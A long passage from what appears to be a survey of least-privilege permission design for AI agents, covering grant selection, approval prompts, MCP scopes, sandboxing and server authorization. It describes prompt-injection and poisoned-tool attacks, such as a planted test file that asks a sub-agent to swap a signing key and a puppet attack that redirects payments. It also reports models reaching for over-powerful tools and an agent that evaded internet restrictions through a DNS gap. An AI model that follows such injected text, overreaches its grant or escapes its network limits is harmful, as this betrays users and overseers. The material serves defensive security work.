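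This benchmark counts a tool as "more powerful" if it has administrator rights, affects more people or systems, makes permanent changes, skips safety checks, or exposes more data than necessary. Models didn't treat these five kinds of power alike. Qwen3.5-397B used tools that skip safety checks in 45.7 per cent of the relevant scenarios, but tools with a needlessly wide effect in only 13.1 per cent. The difference isn't visible in the overall rate. If a real task offered one tool that skips a check and another that affects more people, the benchmark would provide no basis for choosing between them.

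### Which grants models choose

Xu tested six frontier models on choices of this kind. In one experiment, the models saw only the minimal grants for a task, drawn from 98 antichains across both companies' tables, so no choice could count as over-privileged. Going by permission names alone, the models picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6 per cent of the time and the one with the most 20.6 per cent. All six agreed on 39.8 per cent of the antichains.

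For 62 of the 98 antichains, one grant was the smallest, or tied for smallest, on all four risk measures. Although these were the easy cases, the models chose that grant in only 61.6 per cent of the decisions.

The other experiment added larger grants to the options and told models to choose the one with the least additional authority. The 99.0 per cent success rate in picking a minimal grant comes from this experiment, but the models chose the grant with the fewest operations in only 74.1 per cent of the 1,708 decisions. For 22.1 per cent of the choices, another option did at least as well on all four measures and better on at least one. No weighting of the measures justifies those choices, whether someone cares more about deletions or about the number of services.

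A benchmark that checks only for minimality would give these models almost full marks. The experiment doesn't show how often agents make such choices in use, because a deployed agent writes its own permission request instead of picking from a prepared list. It does suggest that a model shouldn't break ties. A program that can read the authorization tables can identify the inferior options without error, as Xu's program did when scoring the replies.

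### Showing agents how powerful their tools are

The models chose better when Xu showed them how many operations each grant allowed. The share of decisions for the narrowest grant rose from 54.6 to 79.9 per cent, and the share for grants that another option matched or beat on every measure fell from 32.3 to 12.9 per cent. With this information, three models chose the narrowest grant almost every time, and the other three chose it in 53.1 to 76.5 per cent of decisions.

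Parkinson and colleagues tested a similar idea on tools, with the privilege notes they added to ToolPrivBench. The percentages below are scenarios that each model completed without any powerful tool when it had the notes, an instruction to follow least privilege, both or neither:

| Model | No help | Notes | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 11.8 | 14.0 | 24.4 | 31.2 |
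| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 41.4 | 63.4 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 19.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8 | 21.5 | 39.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

One scenario, in which Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article, shows why the notes alone made little difference for most models. With no help, the model tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With the notes, it tried all three ordinary tools once before switching. With the notes and the instruction, it retried the first tool, and it worked. The benchmark's main score doesn't penalize a model for using a powerful tool after trying every ordinary one, so the notes appear more effective by that score than in this table.

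The instruction has an advantage that has little to do with privilege, because it tells the model to retry a failed tool and the second attempt always succeeds in these scenarios. If a service stayed down, retrying would only waste time. Claude's low scores also have an innocent explanation, since it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure.

Training and instructions seem to reinforce each other. With the default prompt, the model that Tu and Tu trained to use less authority overreached on ToolPrivBench about as often as the original, in 45.0 per cent of scenarios compared with 45.2. With an explicit instruction about privilege, it overreached in 37.9 per cent, compared with 41.2 for the original.

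The notes also use a single-number scale. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted them for all 3,264 tools, combining authority, scope, permanence, sensitivity and skipped checks into a rating from 1 to 10. An independent rater scored 150 of the tools and came within two points of the model's rating for 88 per cent of them. Most of their disagreements about a tool's class were over whether it only wrote data or was administrative. The ratings may not need to be very precise. When the team replaced 30 per cent of them with random numbers, the two models they tested kept most of the improvement on the main score, though this trial had only 100 scenarios.

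Such tolerance makes sense when every scenario has a clear gap between ordinary and powerful tools. It wouldn't help with the BigQuery scopes, where ranking them by a single penalty would depend on which risk its designer had weighted more heavily. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose penalising agents for extra authority. They acknowledge that administrators define the penalty and that it isn't an objective measure of privilege. In their example, the penalty is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. It rises as an agent comes closer to combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to act on the outside world. They haven't tested how well this works.

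### Showing the alternatives or declaring the rule

A designer can start by having a program list the minimal grants and remove any that another grant matches or beats on every chosen measure. This often leaves one grant, so nobody has to choose. Permissions that let their holder give out further permissions need separate treatment, because counting operations greatly understates their risk.

If several grants remain, Xu recommends showing them to whoever approves the request. MiniScope already asks the user to approve the grant it selects, so its prompt could also offer the alternatives. For BigQuery, it might offer "read and change data in 10 services" or "mostly read-only access to 27 services". An administrator can probably choose between these, but someone who only wanted a list of projects may not know which to pick and will need a default.

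To set a default, the designer must state which risk it minimizes. One rule could choose the grant with the fewest operations that change something, then break ties by the fewest services, which would select `cloud-platform.read-only` for BigQuery. A company whose agents read confidential records might compare the number of services first, which would select `bigquery`. Either rule fits on one line, and a reviewer can check the result against the published table.

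Service providers can remove some of these choices by adding new scopes. The operations a task needs are always in the overlap between its minimal grants, so a scope that covered only the overlap would be smaller than any of them. Between 41.3 and 66.9 per cent of the incomparable pairs were of a type that Xu thinks an intermediate permission could realistically fix. Many of these pairs consist of a broad permission over a small area and a narrow one over a large area.

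New permissions can also create new choices. To manage application registrations on Graph, an agent can use `Application.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 243 endpoints, 153 of which change something. Or it can combine the narrower `AppRegistration.Create` with `Directory.Read.All`, which together reach 297 endpoints, only 20 of which change something. Without `AppRegistration.Create`, the second option wouldn't exist, and an administrator who worries mainly about unwanted changes would be worse off.

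The list of minimal grants therefore needs updating whenever the catalogue changes. Office 365 IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) suggests several ways to spot new permissions, including a short script that exports the current Graph permissions. An administrator could run it on a schedule and recompute the grants when the output changes.

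## Asking for approval and deciding how long a grant lasts

A solver can work out which permissions an agent should request, and a prompt can show the alternatives when any of several grants would be enough. The designer still has to decide when to ask the user and how long the answer applies. For example, an agent that helps with email could ask for access when the user connects the account, when it first needs to open a message, once in every conversation, or before every call.

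### When to ask

Asking for permission at installation settles the question before any work starts, and an administrator can answer for a whole company. ChatGPT and Claude do this when users connect services such as Gmail. According to Zhu and colleagues, the user approves a predefined set of permissions, and later calls go through without further questions. But nobody knows at installation what the agent will do, so developers tend to request enough permissions for every task they can imagine. In 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission to change and delete messages, although its interface advertised only reading.

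Some approvals must be requested before installation, because installing a program may already run code. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires any client with one-click installation of local servers to show the full command first, mark it as potentially dangerous and let the user cancel.

Asking at first use gives the user some context, since someone who has just requested a summary of today's mail can see why the agent needs to read it. But later uses may be nothing like the first. If a user lets the agent send mail to answer a friend, and the permission lasts, the agent can use it next month to send mail on instructions in a stranger's message.

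A session permission ends with the conversation, so an attacker can't use an old approval in a new conversation. It suits people who do one job per conversation. People who start many short conversations have to answer the same question repeatedly, and those who keep one open all day get little protection from the limit.

Asking before every call is the only one of these choices that shows the user what the agent is about to do, including the recipient of an email. Claude did this in 2025 for MCP servers that users had added themselves. The drawback is that the user gets many prompts. OpenAI's coding agent Codex reduced the number by running low-risk operations automatically and asking only about high-risk ones, such as network access. Someone then has to sort the operations by risk, which raises the same difficulties as ranking permissions.

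### How much one answer covers

A permission prompt can cover a single operation or a whole group. The agent in Android Studio, Google's program for writing Android apps, asks about groups. According to Google's *Manage agent permissions*, approving a broad permission such as writing files also authorizes all the related tools, and users can choose "Allow" for a one-time task or "Always allow" for repeated work. If the agent already has read access, it runs common commands such as `ls` and `grep`, which list and search files, without asking.

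Letting one approval cover both reading and searching files adds little risk, since an agent that can read a file could search it anyway. Grouping file writes is riskier because one "Always allow" may cover both correcting a typo in a help page and changing a script that runs on every build.

A prompt about a single operation can still ask the user to approve something broad. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) criticizes prompts that show a command instead of its effect on the user's files, and gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code the script contains. A broader question in plain terms, such as whether the agent may change files outside the project, could be easier to answer correctly.

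### MiniScope's simulated users

MiniScope combines grouped permissions with a choice of how long each one lasts. When an agent needs a scope it doesn't hold, the user can give one of four answers:

| Answer | How long the permission lasts |
|---|---|
| Always allow | All future sessions, unless the user revokes it |
| Allow this session | Until the current session ends |
| Allow once | The current operation only |
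| Don't allow | No permission, and the agent receives an error |

At the start of a session, MiniScope copies the user's permanent permissions and records any new ones in the copy. It discards the copy at the end, so temporary permissions disappear without the user having to remember them.

Zhu and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how often people would see these prompts. A language model wrote a sequence of roughly 500 requests meant to resemble three months of ordinary Gmail use. Four simulated users then responded to the prompts. One always chose "Always allow", one always chose "Allow once", and one chose "Always allow" only for read-only permissions. The fourth was a language model instructed to be careful about security.

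The paper reports confirmation rates of 18 to 60 per cent, depending on the user. A language model playing the user had to confirm about a quarter as often as with a separate prompt for each API method.

The simulation involved no real users, so it can't show whether people would answer sensibly or tolerate the prompts. The range seems to leave out the user who always chose "Always allow". Gmail has ten scopes in MiniScope's hierarchy, and each of this user's answers permanently grants at least one, so the user could see at most ten prompts, or about 2 per cent of 500 requests.

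Judging schemes by how few prompts they show also favours broad permissions. MiniScope prompts users less often than a per-method scheme because each approval covers every method in a scope. A scheme that requested access to the whole account on the first day would show even fewer prompts.

### Whether people read the prompts

Research on phones suggests that few people read permission screens. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each study, 17 per cent of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an app. Only 3 per cent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean. Both studies looked at Android's old installation screens, so the results may not apply to prompts that appear during a task and that the user can refuse.

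People often use agents to save effort, which gives them another reason not to read approval prompts carefully. A prompt every few minutes brings back some of the tedium they wanted to avoid. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, half of whom used them daily. When asked why they used agents, 63.5 per cent said they wanted to hand off tedious or repetitive work, and 50.2 per cent hoped agents would make development less mentally demanding.

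Some users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Some reports involved both. People file reports when something goes wrong, so these figures can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

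Users can also write standing rules that let some actions skip the approval prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that pre-approves certain shell commands. Many of these rules cover any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

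### What a 93 per cent approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's undated engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Writers on agent security often cite this figure, but the post gives no sample size, period or method. In August 2026 Anthropic put the rate at 97 per cent, again without describing the sample.

Both figures show that prompts rarely stop anything, but not that users are careless. If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 of them. Measuring attention requires prompts for which the right answer is known.

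Anthropic ran such a test through a research vendor with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

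The decline during a session is the best evidence here for approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many. The overall rate is harder to apply to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than developers usually are, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

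That check, called auto mode, became the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. A language model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and blocks actions that look dangerous or that the user didn't authorize. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent). The testers had refused six of the 116 it let through, so in this test their review would have added little to the automatic check.

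The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In the engineering post, Anthropic reports that an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In those it missed, the check usually identified the danger but overestimated how far the user's consent extended. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

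People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude shows them, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans may be easier to judge than shell commands, but users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, such as wanting the code written differently.

### How MCP clients request more scopes

MCP's authorization rules follow the idea of asking at first use. They are optional, and they apply to servers that the agent reaches over the web. A local server started as a subprocess takes its credentials from its environment instead. The protocol's maintainers added requests for further scopes in the Model Context Protocol (2025) release of November 2025 and clarified them in July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the process, shown here for a file service:

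1. The client contacts the server without a token. The server refuses, and should name the scopes the client needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The client requests those scopes and the user approves them. If the server named none, the client requests everything on the server's published list of supported scopes.
3. Later, the agent tries to save a file. The server refuses again and should name all the scopes required for this operation, here `files:write`.
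4. The client adds the new scope to the ones it requested before, and asks the user to authorize the combined set.
5. The client retries the operation, and gives up after a few failures.

The fallback in step 2 is safe only if the published list contains just the scopes needed for basic use, as the protocol intends. Otherwise a client can follow the rules and still request every scope at the start.

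Combining old and new scopes in step 4 also keeps the client from losing access it already had. If a client requested only `files:write`, its new token might no longer allow reading, and the next read would trigger another request. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, by the software company WunderGraph, describes an endless loop of this kind that the company ran into when its server named only the scopes for the current operation and the client didn't keep the earlier ones. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains that long tasks often need additional privileges as new information comes in, so clients should keep the scopes they have already requested.

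The rules also require servers to account for scope hierarchies, in which a broader scope implies narrower ones. If a server's developer has defined `files:write` to include reading, the server must accept a `files:write` token for a read instead of sending the user back to approve `files:read`. Each developer defines the hierarchy, so a client can't infer it from the scope names, as with Outlook's mail scopes.

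### Letting a grant expire

The MCP process adds scopes during a task but has no step for giving them back. WorkOS's *MCP*, a post by a company that sells login software, describes an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The call goes through because the user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, when connecting the server. MCP has no standard way for the server to require the user to confirm they are still there before the call runs.

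An expiry time removes permissions that everyone has forgotten, and it limits how long an attacker can use permissions through a stolen token or an injected instruction. But if a grant expires overnight, a job that depends on it stops until someone is awake to renew it. Short grants also lead to more approval prompts, which makes people less likely to read them.

Microsoft recommends that companies give each agent a minimal permanent role and add stronger permissions only while a particular workflow runs. It warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism "becomes permanent access in practice". In its example, a team gives an agent a read-only role, then wants it to fix the problems it finds. The team grants broader access than the new job requires and rarely revisits the grant.

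Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which implements this return to a minimum with leases and a budget. An agent has a *baseline*, the few permissions it always holds, and an *envelope*, the most its owner will let it acquire. It can lease additional permissions within the envelope. Each lease uses part of a budget that refills over time, and more powerful permissions and repeated requests use more of it. When a lease expires, the agent releases it or the budget runs out, the agent falls back to its baseline. If it keeps needing the same permission for legitimate work, the owner can consider adding it to the baseline.

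The proposal's running example is a coding assistant on GitHub. An older type of access token gives it roughly 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, for every repository the user can access. Summarizing one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools. Under the proposal, the assistant could hold those two as its baseline and lease write access when the user asks it to fix a failing build.

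A *ceiling* forbids certain combinations whatever the budget. In the paper's main case, an agent may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or communicate outside. The price of a lease rises as a session approaches this combination:

```
proximity  = forbidden properties the session already has
             / properties in the forbidden combination

multiplier = 1 / (1 − proximity)
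```

The multiplier is 1.5 when a session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses any request that would add the third. If several combinations are forbidden, the one the session is closest to completing sets the multiplier. A session keeps a property after the lease that introduced it ends, because the model's context may still contain a private file that the model no longer has permission to read.

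The ceiling would block some ordinary work. Suppose a stranger reports a bug and the user asks the assistant to fix it in a private repository. The report is untrusted input, the code may count as sensitive data, and saving the fix changes the repository. To get this done, the owner would have to split the work across sessions or relax the rule.

The prices are meant for the agent's planner, which can check the price of every action without getting tired. Access-control researchers proposed similar budgets for people more than twenty years ago, expecting them to save out of self-interest. A language model has no such motive, so Parkinson and colleagues would enforce the budget in separate software and give the planner an explicit goal of keeping costs low. They leave open whether a planner would use the prices reliably.

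### Giving a sub-agent less authority

Agents often divide a job among sub-agents, which can end up with tasks the user never approved. Anthropic points out that a sub-agent receives the main agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so any task looks as if the user had authorized it. Anthropic's auto mode checks the task before the main agent hands it over and reviews the sub-agent's actions when it finishes.

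CapScope, a system for coding agents, limits each sub-agent's permissions. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, show why this is needed with the example of a developer who asks an agent to repair failing tests. The main agent assigns one sub-agent to run the tests and another to edit the code. An attacker has planted a test file that prints an official-looking request to replace the signing key in `src/auth/keys.py`. If every sub-agent has the permissions of the whole task, the one that runs the tests can follow the request and install the attacker's key.

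CapScope works in four steps:

1. Before the agent opens any file, a language model reads the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks this list and freezes it as the ceiling for the task.
2. When the main agent delegates work, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent.
3. CapScope drops every proposed permission that isn't within the ceiling. For instance, a ceiling that allows writing anywhere in `src/` can yield permission to write `src/parser.py`, but not the reverse.
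4. CapScope checks each tool call against the permissions of the sub-agent that made it.

The sub-agent in the example can run the tests and read the notice, but can't edit the source code. If it delegates work, it can pass on only some of its own permissions. The main agent is an exception. It can have read-only access and still give a sub-agent permission to write, because the ceiling for the whole task, rather than its own access, limits what it can delegate. The main agent can therefore coordinate the work without holding every permission itself.

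Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five Python repair tasks, with malicious instructions placed in five kinds of locations, such as source files and test output. They compared it with three alternatives, including a single policy for all the agents in a task, and ran each of the four 75 times. Agents carried out the malicious action in 3 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 with the alternatives. They completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 with the alternatives.

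The result depends on which sub-agent reads the malicious text. An instruction hidden in a source file may reach the sub-agent assigned to edit that file, and CapScope will allow any change within that sub-agent's permissions. The ceiling also depends on a language model's prediction, and Yan and colleagues found such models poor at predicting which files a task needs. If the ceiling is too restrictive, CapScope can ask the user to approve one additional permission. The team switched this option off for the experiment, so the agents made all 68 repairs without approval prompts.

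## Enforcing a grant, and the attacks that stay within it

A user's approval limits a tool server only if other software stops the server from exceeding it. *My Credentials, Please* points out that the approval prompt for a tool call does not restrict which paths the server's process can open. AgentBound adds that restriction by running each server in a container, an isolated environment on the same machine with its own view of the files, settings and network.

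### How AgentBound's sandbox applies a manifest

Bühler and colleagues put the limits around the server rather than around the model or the agent. Many agents use the same servers, so a manifest that ships with a server can apply no matter which agent uses that server. The server's code doesn't need to change.

The containers run on Docker, a common program for packaging and isolating software. A server starts with no privileges and receives only what both its manifest and its user allow. Once the user has approved the runtime permissions, the sandbox applies them in this order:

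1. Docker mounts the approved folders, which makes them visible inside the container. Each mount is either read-only or read-write. The server can't see the rest of the user's disk.
2. The sandbox sets the approved environment variables in the container and leaves out all the others.
3. A start-up script downloads and installs the server's package from npm or PyPI, the public registries for JavaScript and Python packages.
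4. The script looks up the numerical IP address of each approved host and adds a firewall rule that allows outgoing traffic to that address. It then blocks all other traffic.

In the documentation example, the agent can then neither empty the source files nor send their contents to the attacker's address.

The team implemented these controls for files, environment variables and the network, which cover the most common entries in their 296 manifests, and only outlined the rest. On Unix-like systems, Docker can pass a camera or microphone into a container, but the server gets either full access to the device or none. Windows needs separate work. For finer control of devices, and for location, the clipboard and notifications, the team suggests a trusted companion program that runs outside the container and approves or denies each request.

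### Two weak points in the network limits

A malicious package could attack during installation, because package managers can run a package's scripts before the firewall rules are in force. Docker normally attaches mounted folders when it creates a container, so an installation script could read the programmer's source code and send it to any host, even if the list of approved hosts is correct.

A safer design would install the package in one container that holds none of the user's files or secrets, then start the server in another with the limits already on. The start-up script also needs administrative rights over the container's network to write the firewall rules. It has to give up those rights before the server starts and make sure no process left over from the installation still has them, or the server could delete the rules.

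The other weak point is the translation of host names into IP addresses, because the firewall checks only the address. Hosting companies and content delivery networks serve many unrelated websites from the same address. If the documentation site that the user approved in the dialog uses such a network, the rule that allows it also allows every other site at that address, and an attacker may be able to rent one.

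The translation can also block legitimate traffic. Large services change their addresses, and the script looks them up only once, at the start, so a server that runs for days could lose contact with a host the user approved. Bühler and colleagues considered filtering by name with Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of containers, but judged it too heavy for a sandbox on one person's machine. A small local proxy that checks the host name of each connection might be a reasonable compromise, though users would also have to trust the proxy.

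### What the sandbox stopped

The team first wrote a malicious server that tries to steal the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other machines. Without a sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. With the full sandbox, it couldn't read the key at all.

Either limit is enough to stop the theft. For the many servers that need both files and the network, protection depends on which folders and hosts the user approves.

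The team then tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. Four came from a research dataset of attacks on MCP, and ten from a set of deliberately vulnerable servers for security testing. The sandbox stopped nine of the attacks, one of them only in part:

| Attack | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Server contacts a different host from the approved one | 2 | Stopped |
| Poisoned tool description leads the agent to protected resources | 2 | Stopped |
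| Injected prompt leads the agent to protected resources | 1 | Stopped |
| Tool description changes after the user has come to trust the server | 1 | Stopped |
| Server flaw exposes files or a command shell | 2 | Stopped |
| Several attacks combined in one server | 1 | Partly stopped |
| Tool description redirects a payment | 1 | Not stopped |
| SQL injection | 1 | Not stopped |
| Injected prompt affects only the model | 2 | Not stopped |
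| Server flaw that doesn't involve system resources | 1 | Not stopped |

One of the blocked attacks uses an altered Google Maps server. The code appears to contact `maps.googleapis.com`, but one function assembles a second address, `35.34.36.78`, from a list of character codes and uses that instead. A reviewer searching the code for suspicious addresses could easily miss it. The firewall allows only the approved host, so the connection fails however the code constructs the address. The manifest entry for outgoing connections covers both hosts, but the narrower runtime permission blocks the second.

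In the attack with a changing description, a weather tool behaves normally at first. After the third call, its description changes to include an instruction to read a system configuration file and retrieve the keys in it. The NSA warned that this kind of change makes an earlier approval unreliable. The sandbox's limits don't depend on the description, so they still apply after the change.

### Attacks that use permitted access

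One of the attacks that got through starts with a server whose only job is to tell the time. Its tool description includes an instruction to send any cryptocurrency transfer to a "privacy proxy" at a given address. The agent reads the description, then calls a separate wallet server with the attacker's address as the recipient. The wallet server contacts its usual service, so neither container makes a forbidden connection.

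Bühler and colleagues call this a puppet attack, because one server's description controls how the agent uses another server. Separate containers keep the two processes apart, but both tool descriptions go into the same model's input. To stop the payment, a system would need a rule about the recipient.

The SQL injection targets a server for the messaging service WeChat. An attacker supplies text that the server inserts into a database query written in SQL, and the database treats part of the text as a command. The sandbox has to allow the query because the server needs its database. The proper fix is to change the server's code so that it passes the text to the database as data. An administrator could also limit the damage by giving the server a database account that can only read the necessary tables, but AgentBound's vocabulary has no entry for databases.

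A sandbox that mounts a folder lets the server read every file in it, including files the task doesn't need. If a tool is supposed to return project notes and the folder also contains a password file, the server can read both. Approved hosts have a similar problem when anyone can open an account there. An agent with access to a file-sharing service can upload a document to an attacker's account as easily as to the user's.

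Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, describe a leak in which every step is permitted. An agent reads an internal service, summarizes the data through a model and writes a report that can carry confidential information to readers who shouldn't have it. Similarly, SkillGuard missed attacks because they used permissions that the skills had declared.

Zhao and colleagues propose an operating system that gives agents a few specific operations, such as fetching structured data or sending a message, instead of general access to files and the network. A gateway outside the agent's environment would hold the passwords and carry out approved operations. The system would also label data by its source and check the labels before any data leaves. That could catch the leaking report if the labels were right and someone had written a rule for that case. The paper calls the document containing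 the labels and rules a manifest, though they go well beyond a list of capabilities.

### How much the attack tests support

Bühler and colleagues conclude that the sandbox prevents all attacks that target system resources and exceed the permitted limits. This is almost true by the definition of an access limit. But the tests do show that the implementation works as intended on these examples, which is useful because firewall rules and mounts are easy to get wrong.

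The proportion of attacks stopped is weak evidence about attacks in general. Even if the 14 servers were a random sample, nine successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 84 per cent. The sample was not random, since ten of the servers came from a collection built for practice. The sandbox's result also depends on the mix of attacks in that collection, because more SQL injections would have lowered the proportion stopped and more file thefts would have raised it.

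The grants in the tests were also better than many users would manage. The team wrote the manifests by hand or generated and checked them, and a tester consented to the specified permissions. Nobody tested whether an ordinary user would choose the right folder or host.

The tests also used malicious and vulnerable servers, so they don't show how often the sandbox would interfere with the popular servers in the larger sample. Because generated manifests sometimes omit a capability that a server needs, an administrator would want to run the servers a company plans to use through their normal tasks before enforcing the limits company-wide.

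### The cost in time

The sandbox makes servers slower to start, mainly because Docker has to create a container. Bühler and colleagues measured five servers on a MacBook Pro and on a virtual machine running Debian, a version of Linux. These are the average startup times in milliseconds over five runs:

| Server | macOS, no sandbox | macOS, sandbox | Debian, no sandbox | Debian, sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
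| SSH key demonstration | 156.6 | 359.4 | 175.8 | 608.4 |
| Google Maps | 79.2 | 237.4 | 76.0 | 394.6 |
| Weather | 553.9 | 643.3 | 620.2 | 856.6 |
| Time | 342.2 | 502.2 | 495.0 | 675.9 |
| WeChat | 567.0 | 887.6 | 679.3 | 955.1 |

The added time ranges from 89 to 321 milliseconds on macOS and from 181 to 433 on Debian. Once a server is running, the sandbox adds an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on macOS and 0.29 on Debian. The team measured four common operations: reading a file, writing a file, reading an environment variable and fetching text from a web address.

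A language model usually takes far longer than this to answer, so users are unlikely to notice the difference. But the startup figures exclude the time to download and install packages. The sandbox installs them inside the container, and if it does so at every start, users could wait much longer than the times in the table. Even so, speed seems a poor reason to run servers without a sandbox.

### What the limits depend on

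The sandbox protects the user only if the software that enforces it works. Bühler and colleagues say users must trust Docker, the parts of the Linux kernel that isolate containers and filter traffic, and the Python and JavaScript package software. An attacker who finds a serious flaw in Docker could escape the container, even if the manifest is short and accurate. The team suggests adding AppArmor or SELinux, two Linux systems that further limit what programs can do.

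A configuration mistake can have the same result as a software flaw. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a server with access to Docker's control socket, through which programs send Docker commands. The server can use the socket to start a second container with full privileges and the whole disk mounted. The catalogue therefore advises administrators never to mount that socket in a server's container.

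The catalogue also describes a compromised server that writes a malicious script to a mounted folder and executes it to take over the host. A script that runs inside the container should remain under the container's limits, so the danger is greater if somebody later runs it outside. For example, a coding agent's server with permission to edit a project's build script could insert malicious code without exceeding its grant, and the developer might run that script the next morning with full rights.

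Users also need to know which programs are inside the sandbox. Docker's *MCP gateway* documentation warns that local MCP servers run on the host, outside Docker's agent sandbox. If the command for a local server starts a container, that container has Docker's ordinary isolation instead of the sandbox's. A user could therefore confine an agent and still give it tools that reach the host's files and network.

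The network filter has to cover indirect routes too. The firewall rules that AgentBound writes with the Linux tool `iptables` apply to IPv4, the older form of internet address, so a sandbox must block or filter the newer IPv6 separately. A program can also send out stolen text by putting it in a host name that it looks up through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns host names into IP addresses. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that an OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions in September 2026 through a gap in DNS filtering.

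Zhao and colleagues would reduce the amount of software that must be trusted by having a very small kernel enforce the isolation. Experts could verify or closely audit such a kernel, whereas the Linux kernel is far too large for that. Their design still assumes that the processor's isolation works and that the manifests, company policies and human approvals come from a trusted source. Even a perfect kernel would enforce a mistaken approval.

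### Servers that confuse their callers

A container limits what a server can reach but doesn't identify who is calling it. Huang and colleagues studied this problem, which they call caller identity confusion. For example, a user authorizes a server to post messages on Slack, and the server keeps that access in memory. Later, another agent connects and asks the server to post a message. If the server checks only whether it has access to Slack, the message goes out under the first user's authorization. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because Slack receives a valid request from a server it recognizes.

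This happens partly because a language model sits between the user and the server. Ordinary web software usually passes on the user's identity with each request. A model may keep no record of who the user is, and developers can't rely on it to pass that identity on. Many developers therefore ask the user to authorize the server once and reuse that authorization, which also spares the user repeated prompts.

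The team built a program to find such servers. It locates the code for each tool, follows it to sensitive operations, such as running a command or opening a file, and looks for an authorization check along the way. If the code leaves it unclear whether access is checked, the program runs the tool and observes whether the call succeeds.

The 2,846 servers with insecure authorization, 46.4 per cent of the 6,137 in the study, have three kinds of weakness:

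| Weakness | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result stored and reused | 242 |
| Checks during use that rely on shared memory or cover only some calls | 1,639 |

The counts add up to more than 2,846 because some servers have more than one weakness. The largest group is the least clear-cut, since these servers check authorization during use but may apply it inconsistently.

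The overall rate depends on which servers one counts. The paper's breakdown lists 2,554 secure servers and 2,846 insecure ones, but omits the other 737. Of the 5,400 servers with a recorded result, 52.7 per cent are insecure. Popular servers don't seem to be more secure, since 43 of the 66 with more than 1,000 GitHub stars are insecure, though that is a small group.

Some of these may be false alarms, because a safe server can appear insecure if the program misses an authorization check. In a test on 100 projects, the program's recall for authorization was 92.3 per cent in Python and 90.1 per cent in JavaScript and TypeScript.

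An insecure server can be attacked only if a second caller can reach it. A local server that an agent starts as a subprocess normally communicates only with that agent, so a missing check does little harm unless someone makes the server available over a network. The 46.4 per cent figure therefore measures how common the weakness is in code, and probably overstates the share of installations a stranger could exploit. Huang and colleagues separately examined 87 popular MCP projects and found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

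Containers help with some of these cases. One server in the study passes its callers' arguments to the version-control program Git, whose settings an attacker can use to run other commands. A container would confine those commands to the mounted repository and approved hosts. It would not stop the Slack message, because the server involved needs both the access token and the connection to Slack for its normal work. Huang and colleagues therefore regard sandboxes as a way to reduce the damage without removing the cause.

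They recommend that a server create a separate session for each connection and tie the authorization to that session and its caller. The server would then check every tool call against the session. Their sample code compares a client name supplied by the caller with a stored one. An attacker who knows the name could supply it too, so a real server would need stronger proof of identity. For local servers, a simpler option is to start a separate copy for each agent, with its own container and credentials.

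## Auditing a declaration against what the software does

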